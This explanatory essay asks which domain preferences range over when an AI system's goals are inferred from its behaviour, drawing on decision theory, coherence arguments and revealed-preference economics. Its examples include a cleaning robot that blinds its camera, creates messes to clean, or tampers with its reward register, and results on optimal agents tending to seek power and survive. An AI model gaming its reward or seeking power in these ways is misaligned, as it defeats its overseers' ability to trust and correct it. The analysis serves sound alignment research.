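# What preferences should range over when an AI system's goals are inferred from its behavior

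## What does it mean for preferences to range over something?

A preference ranks one thing above another, as when someone prefers tea to coffee. The set of things it compares is its *domain*. Economists and decision theorists usually settle the domain first, by listing the options, and then ask how a person ranks them. Anyone who tries to infer an AI system's goals from its behavior also has to settle the domain, but has no list of options to start from. The system might have preferences about the state of the world, its sensor readings, the course of events, or some condition of its own hardware or software.

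A *goal attribution* is the claim that a system pursues a particular goal, made to explain or predict what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that knowing an agent's goals helps to explain and predict its behavior. Evaluators of AI systems need goal attributions to predict behavior in untested situations, because they can test a system in only a few situations and its users will put it into many more.

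### One robot, four goals

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. Suppose such a robot has swept the floor every morning for a month, and someone wants to know what it is after. There are at least four candidates:

- It wants a clean room. This is a preference over *world states*, where a world state is a description of how the environment is at one moment, whether or not the robot can perceive it.
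- It wants a camera image of a clean floor. This is a preference over *observations*, meaning what reaches the robot through its inputs at one moment.
- It wants to have swept the floor itself. This is a preference over *histories* (also called trajectories), the whole sequence of states or observations and actions up to some moment.
- It wants a high number in its reward register, the piece of memory that holds its current score. This is a preference over *internal states*, conditions of the agent itself.

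Amodei and colleagues discuss versions of all four. A robot meant to keep an office clean might close its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing messes, or make new messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them. An agent with enough freedom of action could also tamper with whatever computes its reward. Russell and Norvig (1995) had already warned about manufactured messes in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They wrote that if you score a cleaning agent by the dirt it picks up, a clever one will carry in a load of dirt each morning. In a later edition, the agent dumps the dirt back on the floor and starts again. That edition advises designers to score states of the environment rather than states of the agent, because an agent scored on its own states could succeed by deluding itself.

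All of that is advice to people who choose what to reward. The observer has the reverse problem, with the conduct in hand and the goal missing. On an ordinary morning the conduct is no help. Say there are crumbs on the floor, and the robot can sweep or wait:

| Action | Floor | Camera image | Robot's own sweeping | Reward register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | clean | clean floor | one sweep | 1 |
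| Wait | dirty | dirty floor | none | 0 |

Sweeping is the best action whichever column the robot cares about, so watching it sweep for thirty mornings like this gives no more information about which column that is than watching it for one. The columns match only because of contingent facts about the office: the camera works, nobody else sweeps, and the register takes its value from the camera. If someone tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, the goals no longer lead to the same behavior, so experiments of this kind can separate them.

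### Policies, dynamics, rewards and utilities

Russell and Norvig define an *agent* as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. They meant this loosely, as a tool for analysis, and treated a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability distribution over starting states, and three further ingredients that matter a good deal for goal attribution:

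- The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the office, this covers the chance that a sweep really removes the crumbs.
- The *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The standard assumption is that the agent picks its policy to maximize the expected value of the discounted sum

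$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a clean floor stays clean. A robot that sweeps at once collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A robot that waits one step before sweeping collects 9, so the discount factor gives it a reason to sweep sooner.

A *utility function* is more general. It assigns a number to each item in the domain, whatever the domain is, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. The classical justification is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no cycles in its preferences, does not reverse them abruptly under tiny changes in probability, and does not change its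 preference between two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one. Then there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The function is unique up to replacing $u$ by $au + b$ with $a > 0$.

Those axioms don't specify what an outcome is. An outcome can be a whole trajectory, as it is when Subramani and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning, or the state of the room at a single moment. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), stresses that no theorem of this kind requires an agent's utility function to be defined over states rather than trajectories. Anyone who wants that restriction has to argue for it on other grounds.

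The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ above takes the state as its input, which assumes *full observability*, meaning that the agent sees the true state of the world. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in a fully observable grid world partly so that it would have no hidden facts to form beliefs about. A robot with one camera, by contrast, may not see crumbs under the desk. Under this kind of *partial observability*, the state $s_t$ is hidden and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may be noisy and incomplete. The agent must act on its record so far, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, so its policy becomes $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. A full history $\tau = (s_1, o_1, a_1, \dots, s_N, o_N, a_N)$ also includes the hidden states. Wanting a clean room and wanting an image of one are different goals only under partial observability, because otherwise the observation is the state.

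### How the domains nest

Any preference over world states can be rewritten as a preference over histories. If $v(s)$ is the value of a state, set

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t v(s_t)$$

and the agent's choices stay exactly as they were. The same trick works for observations. Levine gives an example from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations that the agent would like to receive. The matching utility on histories is $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(o_t)$.

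It also works for the reward register, provided that the description of each state includes the robot's own circuits. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as coming from the environment, but Amodei and colleagues note that in a real machine, some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it. An internal state is therefore also part of the world. Listing it as a separate domain is still useful in practice, because a machine may be able to change its register without changing anything else in the room.

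The reverse translation often fails. If the state records only the condition of the floor, then a morning when the robot sweeps and a morning when a human cleaner sweeps while the robot stands by both produce the state sequence dirty, clean, clean. Every function $v$ on states gives the two mornings the same total, but a robot that wants to have done the sweeping prefers the first. A reward on transitions, $R(s,a,s')$, can capture this particular goal because the action is one of its arguments.

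Other goals depend on more than the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every year of the next thousand. We couldn't tell whether the author had succeeded from the state of the world in any one year, because the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Rohin Shah gave him another example, a musician who wants to play a great song in full and would not be satisfied with playing the last note and having a false memory of the rest.

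Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and worked out, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Utility functions on trajectories can express some rankings that discounted rewards cannot. For example, suppose the goal is "the floor is clean at some point" and a robot sweeps a dirty floor with probability $p$ at each step. The floor eventually gets clean with probability 1 if $p$ is above zero, and never gets clean if $p = 0$. The goal therefore ranks all positive values of $p$ as equal and above zero. A discounted sum cannot produce this ranking because it varies continuously with the policy, so if it has the same value at every positive $p$, it has that value at zero too.

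Preferences can also range over probability distributions over histories. For example, a robot might want at least an even chance of a clean floor and not care about improving the odds beyond that. Maximizing the expected value of a utility function on histories cannot reproduce this preference.

Preferences can still range over the smaller domain of states if each state records more information. If the state includes a tally of the robot's sweeps, "having swept the floor itself" becomes a preference over states. Ngo illustrates the drawback with a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. As a ranking of cities, these preferences form a cycle and look irrational. But the traveler comes home slightly older, with new memories and perhaps a sunburn. If the state records all of that, the traveler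 never returns to the same state and the cycle disappears. However, a state that includes a complete memory of the past is effectively a history.

Amodei and colleagues point out that there is always a reward function on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, though it is often far too complicated to use. It scores each of the robot's records by the expected utility given that record, $\tilde{u}(h) = \mathbb{E}[u(\tau) \mid h]$, where $h$ is the complete record at the end. Every policy then has the same expected score under $\tilde{u}$ as under $u$. So as long as the office doesn't change, a robot that wants a clean room behaves identically to one with a sufficiently elaborate goal about camera records. Their behavior diverges when someone changes the camera, because $\tilde{u}$ was calculated using the old camera's reliability.

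A large domain therefore makes preferences harder for the observer to infer. If the floor is either clean or dirty, there are three possible preferences over its condition: clean is better, dirty is better, or it makes no difference. Over ten steps with two actions available at each, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, sequences of floor conditions and actions, and a utility function on histories can rank them in any order. The possible rankings include the three simple preferences and a vast number of others.

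### Identifiable goals and vacuous ones

A goal is *identifiable* when the data determine it, except for differences that don't affect any prediction of interest. Behavior can't reveal the scale of a utility function, for example, but this doesn't matter because doubling every utility changes no choice. Whether a difference matters can depend on the situation. Mistaking "wants a clean room" for "wants a high register" is harmless while the robot can't change the register, but serious if someone is about to give it write access to its own memory.

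Behavioral experiments can identify a goal in principle, but Arghal and colleagues say this requires full observability, an agent that maximizes utility optimally, perfect generalization to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Full observability is an especially awkward assumption here because it removes the difference between the room and the image of the room before the experiment starts. An agent's beliefs also make its goal harder to identify because, as Levine notes, the same behavior fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A robot that sweeps a spotless floor may like sweeping, or it may want a clean floor and mistake a shadow for dirt.

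A goal attribution is *vacuous* when it would fit whatever the system did, so that no behavior could count against it. Unrestricted preferences over histories have this defect, because any policy at all maximizes some utility function on histories. Ngo's traveler, on this reading, simply likes going around in circles. (Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for trajectories, though he stood by the broad thrust of the argument.)

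Attributing preferences over a narrower domain can rule out some behavior. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers agents that care only about the state at some final time, and shows that some policies are optimal for such agents only if all final states are worth the same to them. Suppose a robot could leave the floor clean or dirty at no cost, and always leaves it as it found it. If this is optimal, then a dirty floor must be at least as good as a clean one, because the robot leaves dirty floors dirty, and a clean floor must be at least as good as a dirty one, because it leaves clean floors clean. The two must therefore be equally good, which refutes the claim that the robot cares how the floor ends up. The exception for equal values matters because any behavior is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all final states, so saying that the robot is indifferent is vacuous too.

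An attribution can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If the robot were able to sweep but left the crumbs every morning, that would count against all four goals in the table, so none of them is vacuous. But a month of sweeping does not identify which of the four the robot has. A small domain does not guarantee a correct answer either. An observer who considers only the condition of the floor cannot infer the goal "wants to have swept it itself". This observer will expect the robot to do nothing when a human has already cleaned the floor, but the robot may look for dirt to tip out so that it can sweep it up.

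## Does every behavior maximize some utility function?

Yes, provided that the utility function can depend on the system's own actions. The proof is very short. Suppose an observer knows a robot's entire policy and so can tell, for every history $h$, which action $a$ comes next. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

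and let the robot's total utility be the sum of $U$ over all steps. The robot's own policy earns 1 at every step. A policy that acts differently at some step earns less, so the robot's policy maximizes $U$.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, popularized this construction, which had appeared in earlier work. Shah used it to criticize a popular argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The argument holds that theorems about rational choice show that a very capable system will look like an expected utility maximizer, and that expected utility maximizers pursue their goals relentlessly. Shah's counterexample is a robot that just twitches, say because someone has wired its motors to a random number generator. It maximizes the $U$ that assigns 1 to each twitch it in fact makes. But it isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, and it won't defend its power supply. If it breaks down, the matching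 $U$ assigns its highest value to breaking down at that moment.

The construction needs a change when actions can end the run early. Suppose the policy sends the robot down the stairs at step 3, and the fall ends the run. Following the policy scores 3, but avoiding the stairs and then following the policy for the rest of a 100-step run scores 99. If $U$ instead gives 0 to every action after the first departure from the policy, avoiding the stairs scores only 2. For a policy that chooses at random, $U$ has to give 1 to every action the policy might take. The policy is then optimal, but so is any other mixture of the same actions.

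All of this works only if $U$ takes the action as an argument. If the policy depends on the past, $U$ must also take the history as an argument, as with a robot that sweeps every third day whatever the floor looks like. If the policy depends only on the present state, a reward on state-action pairs is enough, though a reward on states alone often isn't.

### Two rooms, four policies

Suppose the robot works in an office with a left room, L, and a right room, R. At each step it can stay where it is or switch rooms, and it always succeeds. Let the reward be $x$ for each step that ends in L and $y$ for each step that ends in R. The robot's choice at one step doesn't affect which rewards it can get later, so at each step it only has to compare $x$ with $y$.

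| Policy | In L | In R | Optimal under a state-only reward when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stay | stay | $x = y$ |
| Always switch | switch | switch | $x = y$ |
| Go to L | stay | switch | $x \ge y$ |
| Go to R | switch | stay | $y \ge x$ |

A robot that always stays in its room acts optimally only if the two rooms have equal utility, for the same reason as the robot that left every floor as it found it. A robot that always switches chooses R when it is in L and L when it is in R, so it must be indifferent between them too.

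Suppose the reward can also depend on actions, and it pays 1 whenever the robot does what its policy prescribes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy earns 10 starting from either room. Any other policy takes a wrong action in at least one room, and earns at most 9 if it starts there. Each of the four policies is therefore uniquely optimal for some reward on actions. The robot's behavior can rule out the hypothesis that it cares only which room it is in and isn't indifferent, but no behavior can rule out the hypothesis that it may have preferences about the moves themselves.

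The smaller domain rules out far more policies if the observer doesn't allow ties. In an office with ten rooms, all one step apart, there are ten billion deterministic policies. If the robot has a single favorite room, only ten of these can be optimal, one for each possible favorite. If several rooms can tie for best, any policy that has at least one room it never chooses can be optimal, because the observer can give that room a low reward and all the others the same higher one. This rules out only the 3,628,800 policies, about one in 2,800, that choose every room from some starting room. The claim that the robot has a single favorite room is therefore much easier to disprove than the claim that it has some preference among rooms, and it predicts much more about what the robot will do.

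*A simple toy coherence theorem* proves the general version for preferences over final states. Two final states conflict if the policy sometimes reaches the first when it could have reached the second, and sometimes does the reverse. A policy is optimal only for an indifferent agent exactly when its conflicts link all the final states in a chain. If the policy is only nearly optimal, a conflict still shows that two states are nearly equal in value. But the result fails if the observer can add arbitrary rewards at earlier steps. Any policy is then optimal, because a large enough reward for whatever the robot does next outweighs the value of the final state.

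The problem also returns if each state includes a permanent log of the robot's moves. The state is then effectively a history and never recurs, so for any policy, an observer can rank the final states so that the policy is optimal.

### When coherent preferences predict something

Shah's construction shows that coherent preferences are compatible with any behavior, but they might still make some behaviors more likely. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, found that whether they do depends on what the preferences range over.

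Turner's argument works by shuffling values among outcomes. Suppose the robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a closet that locks once the robot enters, and the other leads to a hallway with three rooms, any of which the robot can enter. The robot cares only about where it ends up. If we give the four places four different values, there are 24 ways to shuffle those values among them. The closet gets the highest value in 6 of the shuffles, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18. So whatever four values we start with, the hallway is the better choice in three-quarters of the shuffles, because it leads to more places.

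Suppose the preferences instead range over histories that include the robot's actions. After going through a door, the robot presses one of three buttons. In the hallway the buttons open different rooms, while in the closet they do nothing. But pressing different buttons still makes different histories, so each door leads to three of them. Swapping the values of the closet histories with those of the hallway histories turns every utility function that favors the closet into one that favors the hallway, and vice versa. Exactly half of the relabelings favor each door, so we have no basis for predicting which door the robot will choose.

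The numbers are far more lopsided in Turner's own example. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies": its later actions no longer affect what it sees. Only one observation history is then possible, whereas starting with the second pixel leaves $10^{196}$ possible histories. For every utility function on observation histories, at least $10^{196}$ out of $10^{196}+1$ relabelings make survival at least as good as death. With a 2-by-2 image and a reward on states, the fraction falls to 16 out of 17, because a survivor can end at any of 16 images and a dead agent at only one. The tendency to favor survival disappears for utility functions on histories of both actions and observations.

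Coherent preferences over lotteries correspond to utility functions by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so relabeling works the same way for preferences and utility functions. Learning that an agent has coherent preferences over states gives you some evidence that it will keep its options open, but learning only that it has coherent preferences over action-observation histories gives you no evidence about what it will do. Both claims concern what to expect from an agent before observing its behavior, and Turner's argument for the second assumes a deterministic environment.

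In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) had already proved a related result for Markov decision processes: certain symmetries of the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, places it among several attempts to formalize instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that agents with many different goals would find power useful. But these theorems rely on counting relabelings, which gives a probability only if the relabelings are about equally likely, and training doesn't draw a system's goals at random from all possible relabelings. Turner later added a note to the pixel argument, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to AI alignment, partly because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

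### Fernandez and Grace reply to Shah

Ronny Fernandez accepts that every system maximizes some utility function, but thinks a more useful test is whether treating the system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. For a chess program it often is, because asking what you would play if you wanted to win is far easier than working out the next move from the source code by hand. For the twitching robot, a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the behavior perfectly. A program that models the whole world and then selects the twitches that maximize $U$ is longer and predicts nothing more. Nor does $U$ help you predict the robot in advance, since you have to know what the robot does before you can write $U$ down. Fernandez compares explaining the robot this way to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

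Shah replied that this makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical training find it easiest to predict a laptop by treating it as if it wanted something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. I think this objection succeeds against only half of the proposal.

It counts against asking which model is easiest for a particular person to use. Fernandez also suggests looking for the shortest program that predicts the behavior, whose length depends on the choice of programming language only up to an additive constant. This test doesn't require the full policy, but it needs a record long enough for a compact explanation to be shorter than a list of what happened.

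Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two other objections. The first is that Shah's argument is about which behavior is logically possible, when what matters is how probable it is. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it can make some behavior much less likely. The second is that coherence depends on whether an agent's behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can invent a utility function that fits the behavior.

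In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The program may like agreeing to things, in which case nothing is wrong. But suppose it prefers better memberships and also prefers saving money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison. Then it has ended up paying $6 a week for evening access when it could have had the ordinary membership for $5, and by its own standards it has a reason to change. Its makers and users have a similar reason to change it, and competition may favor programs that don't waste money this way.

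Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started but less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. So pressure toward coherence would usually make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like internal preferences.

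An observer needs more than behavior to apply this reply. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who can't agree where to go. The cars look the same from outside, so to tell them apart you have to look inside or wait to see which one drives off.

### What the observer has to know

Shah's construction takes the whole policy as given, including what the robot would do after histories that never occur. An observer who has watched one run knows much less. In the two-room office, a robot that starts in L and stays there could be following "always stay" or "go to L", and only a run starting in R would tell them apart. A run that goes L, R, L refutes a lasting preference for one room over the other. But if the robot cares only about its final state, a single run can't refute anything, since the observer can always say the robot wanted to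 end up where it did.

In a later exchange, Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if you have a system's full counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. Since $U$ fits any full policy, this concession makes sense only if the observer also narrows the domain, as in the two-room case, or if the counterfactuals go beyond a policy for one environment and include choices between lotteries. Shah added that the concession doesn't rescue the abstract argument about AI risk, which assumes only that a system is intelligent and so has no such data to use.

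Lotteries can refute a utility function even when the outcomes are whole histories. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be three complete histories. Suppose the robot prefers $A$ to $B$, but prefers a coin toss between $B$ and $C$ to a coin toss between $A$ and $C$. The first preference requires $u(A) > u(B)$. The second requires

$$\tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(C) > \tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(C),$$

which means $u(B) > u(A)$. No utility function on the three histories satisfies both. The theorem that Levine states assumes that we know the agent's preferences over all lotteries, and with $N$ outcomes, just $N$ numbers have to account for infinitely many possible choices. Without chance, as Shah points out, the axioms require little more than a ranking without cycles.

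| What the observer knows | Can it refute a strict preference among states? | Can it refute preferences over histories with actions? |
|---|---|---|
| One run | sometimes | no |
| The full policy in one environment | yes, if states can recur | no |
| Preferences over all lotteries | yes | yes |

The case in the last row is hard to reach in practice. Choosing a lottery is itself an action. If the histories include that choice, then getting $A$ outright and getting $A$ from a coin toss are different outcomes, so the inconsistency disappears.

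### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy if it can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer, though people often attach that claim to these theorems. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms about preferences, and dominated strategies don't appear in it.

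Thornley mainly doubts completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. They may well still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such an agent might lose money by trading the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if it knows in advance which trades are coming. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a similar rule for avoiding Dutch books, which are sets of bets or trades that guarantee a loss.

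Shah answered with a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. Under this theorem, if nobody can pump money out of an agent by leading it around a circle of trades, its preferences have no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent can have preferences without cycles and still not maximize expected utility. Shah's setup also assumes completeness, because the agent in it can put a price on every swap.

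Whether Thornley's agent maximizes a utility function depends on the function's domain. Suppose the agent trades the egg for the album one day. On another day, when it has never been offered the egg, it gives up the album for the egg minus a dollar. A utility function on the goods themselves would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the album. It would also have to rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, because the agent prefers to keep the dollar. No function can meet all three conditions, but Shah's $U$, which is defined on histories and actions, fits the agent's behavior exactly.

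## How do economists decide when two options are the same?

Thornley's trader looks inconsistent if an egg is the same option whenever someone offers it, and consistent if the earlier offers are part of the option. Economists have faced this problem since the 1930s, because they infer preferences from purchases. They can show that a shopper's choices are inconsistent only if the shopper has chosen among the same goods more than once, so they have to decide which goods count as the same.

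### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without mentioning preference or utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), the main motive was that most economists thought utility couldn't be measured. Samuelson started from what anyone can observe, which is what a person bought and what else they could have bought with the same money. He assumed that if a person buys one batch of goods when they could afford another, they won't buy the second batch when they could afford the first. Economists call this the *weak axiom of revealed preference*.

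The weak axiom only rules out contradictions between two choices. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea never reverses a choice between two drinks, but no ranking fits all three choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that ruled out longer cycles too, and it implied everything about demand that the older theory of preferences did. An observer only ever has a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from such a list.

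Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a modern statement of Afriat's result. A bundle $x$ lists the quantity of each good, and it costs $p \cdot x$ at prices $p$. Suppose that in purchase $t$ the buyer chose bundle $x^t$ at prices $p^t$. Then $x^t$ is *revealed preferred* to $x^s$ if $x^s$ cost no more at those prices ($p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$), and *strictly* revealed preferred if $x^s$ cost less. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out any chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

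Afriat proved that if the purchases satisfy GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them, meaning that no affordable bundle ever had a higher utility than the one the buyer chose. The reverse also holds, because a chain that GARP forbids would require some bundle to have a higher utility than itself. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is better. The theorem needs some assumption of this sort because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases. Indifference between all final states fitted every robot in the same way.

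To run the test, the observer looks for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

Roughly, $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle and $\lambda^t$ is the value of a little more money at that moment. These numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. A computer can find them quickly, so researchers can test long lists of choices, including choices by language models.

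Suppose a shop sells bread and apples. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a bag of apples costs 2, and a buyer takes one loaf and two bags. On Tuesday a loaf costs 2 and a bag costs 1, and the same buyer takes two loaves and one bag.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On Monday the buyer could have bought two loaves and one bag for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on more of either, but didn't, which requires $U(1,2) > U(2,1)$. Tuesday's purchase requires the opposite. In terms of Afriat's inequalities, Monday gives $u^2 \le u^1 - \lambda^1$ and Tuesday gives $u^1 \le u^2 - \lambda^2$. Adding them gives $\lambda^1 + \lambda^2 \le 0$, which is impossible because both numbers are positive. Indifference between the bundles can't explain these purchases either, since each day the buyer gave up the other bundle and some extra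 food.

Had the buyer taken (3, 1) on Monday and (1, 3) on Tuesday, there would be no conflict. Each bundle costs 5 on its own day and 7 on the other, so the buyer never turned down one for the other. We can set both $u$'s to 0 and both $\lambda$'s to 1, and Afriat's construction then gives

$$U(b,a) = \min(b + 2a,\; 2b + a) - 5$$

for $b$ loaves and $a$ bags. Nothing the buyer could afford on either day scores above 0, and both purchases score exactly 0. Other functions fit these two purchases as well. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but not that the observer has found the buyer's own.

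### Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread

The contradiction in the first example depends on treating Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread as the same good. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green write in their standard graduate textbook that, strictly, "bread today and tomorrow should be viewed as distinct commodities" (quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*).

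If we take the textbook at its word, the shop sells four goods: Monday bread, Monday apples, Tuesday bread and Tuesday apples. The buyer has made a single purchase of (1, 2, 2, 1) at prices (1, 2, 2, 1), for a total of 10. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so the inconsistency is gone. One utility function that fits is

$$U = b_{\text{Mon}} + 2a_{\text{Mon}} + 2b_{\text{Tue}} + a_{\text{Tue}},$$

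which belongs to a buyer who values each good at exactly its price on the day. No bundle that costs 10 or less can score above 10, and the buyer's bundle scores 10. But the same recipe works for whatever the buyer had bought, on these two days or on any number of days. Like Shah's $U$, it takes its numbers from the record after the fact, and nothing in the record can count against it.

Economists restore the test by assuming more about the utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues mention a 1989 result by Browning for buyers whose total utility is a sum over periods, $U(x^1) + U(x^2) + \dots$, with the same $U$ in each. The goods are still dated, but the dates no longer affect their value. If our buyer had swapped the two days' bundles, total utility would have been the same, but each bundle would have cost 4 instead of 5, leaving 2 to spend on more food. The original purchases therefore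 can't be optimal for any increasing $U$ of this form.

Browning's form assumes that the buyer likes bread equally on both days and that Monday's dinner has no effect on Tuesday's appetite. If the buyer was expecting guests on Tuesday who eat a lot of bread, the buyer fails the test even though nothing is wrong with their preferences. We can't tell from the purchases alone whether the buyer was inconsistent or Tuesday was different.

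Treating goods on different days as the same is also hard to avoid once we allow for indifference. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, pointed out that someone who is indifferent between $x$ and $y$ may take $x$ one time and $y$ another without contradiction, although this violates Samuelson's original axiom. Textbooks deal with this by counting every acceptable option on a menu as chosen. But to learn which options are acceptable, an observer has to offer the same menu repeatedly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking notes that even a thousand choices of $y$ don't prove that $x$ is unacceptable, because the chooser might take $x$ next time. Each repetition also happens later than the last, so the procedure assumes that the goods haven't changed in the meantime.

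### The second-largest slice of cake

Options can differ in more than their dates. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Sen's best-known case is a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one.

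If the options are slices, the guest has chosen small over medium and then medium over small. This violates the weak axiom, as Dietrich and List point out, even though it's sensible behavior. If each option is a slice together with the menu it was chosen from, the guest never chose between the same two things twice. Taking the medium slice is greedy only when it's the largest on the plate.

The second description is the cake counterpart of dated bread, and it has the same cost. With three slices, there are four menus that offer a real choice: three pairs and the full plate. A guest who always takes exactly one slice can respond to them in $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ ways. The number of these that fit some strict ranking of the options depends on how we describe an option:

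| Description of an option | Response patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|
| the slice | 6 of 24 |
| the slice, and whether it is the largest on offer | 10 of 24 |
| the slice, and the whole menu | 24 of 24 |

The polite guest's choices are consistent under the second description but not the first. The second description still rules out some behavior. A guest might take the large slice from a full plate but the small one when only the small and large slices are there. That guest prefers the largest slice to the small one when the plate is full, but reverses that preference when there are only two slices. If the description includes the whole menu, any guest's choices count as consistent.

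There is therefore a useful description of the options between one under which polite choices are inconsistent and one under which any choices are consistent. But an observer needs to know about table manners to find it. A visitor from a culture where people avoid the smallest slice would distinguish the options differently, and so would accept different patterns of choice as consistent.

Suppose you take an apple and leave a banana. In *Objects of revealed preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that you may prefer apples, or you may have wanted to leave the banana for him, or you may like taking whatever is on the left. You might even care about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. An observer who doesn't assume in advance what you care about has to include all of this in the description of each option, and then no option ever appears in two different choices.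 Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz thinks this often misrepresents what people value, because real people also care about who gets the banana. He knows of no good solution.

### Broome's rule and who gets to apply it

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

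In Broome's example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences are circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, the two outcomes are different if it is rational to care about having been a coward. Otherwise they are the same outcome, and Maurice is inconsistent.

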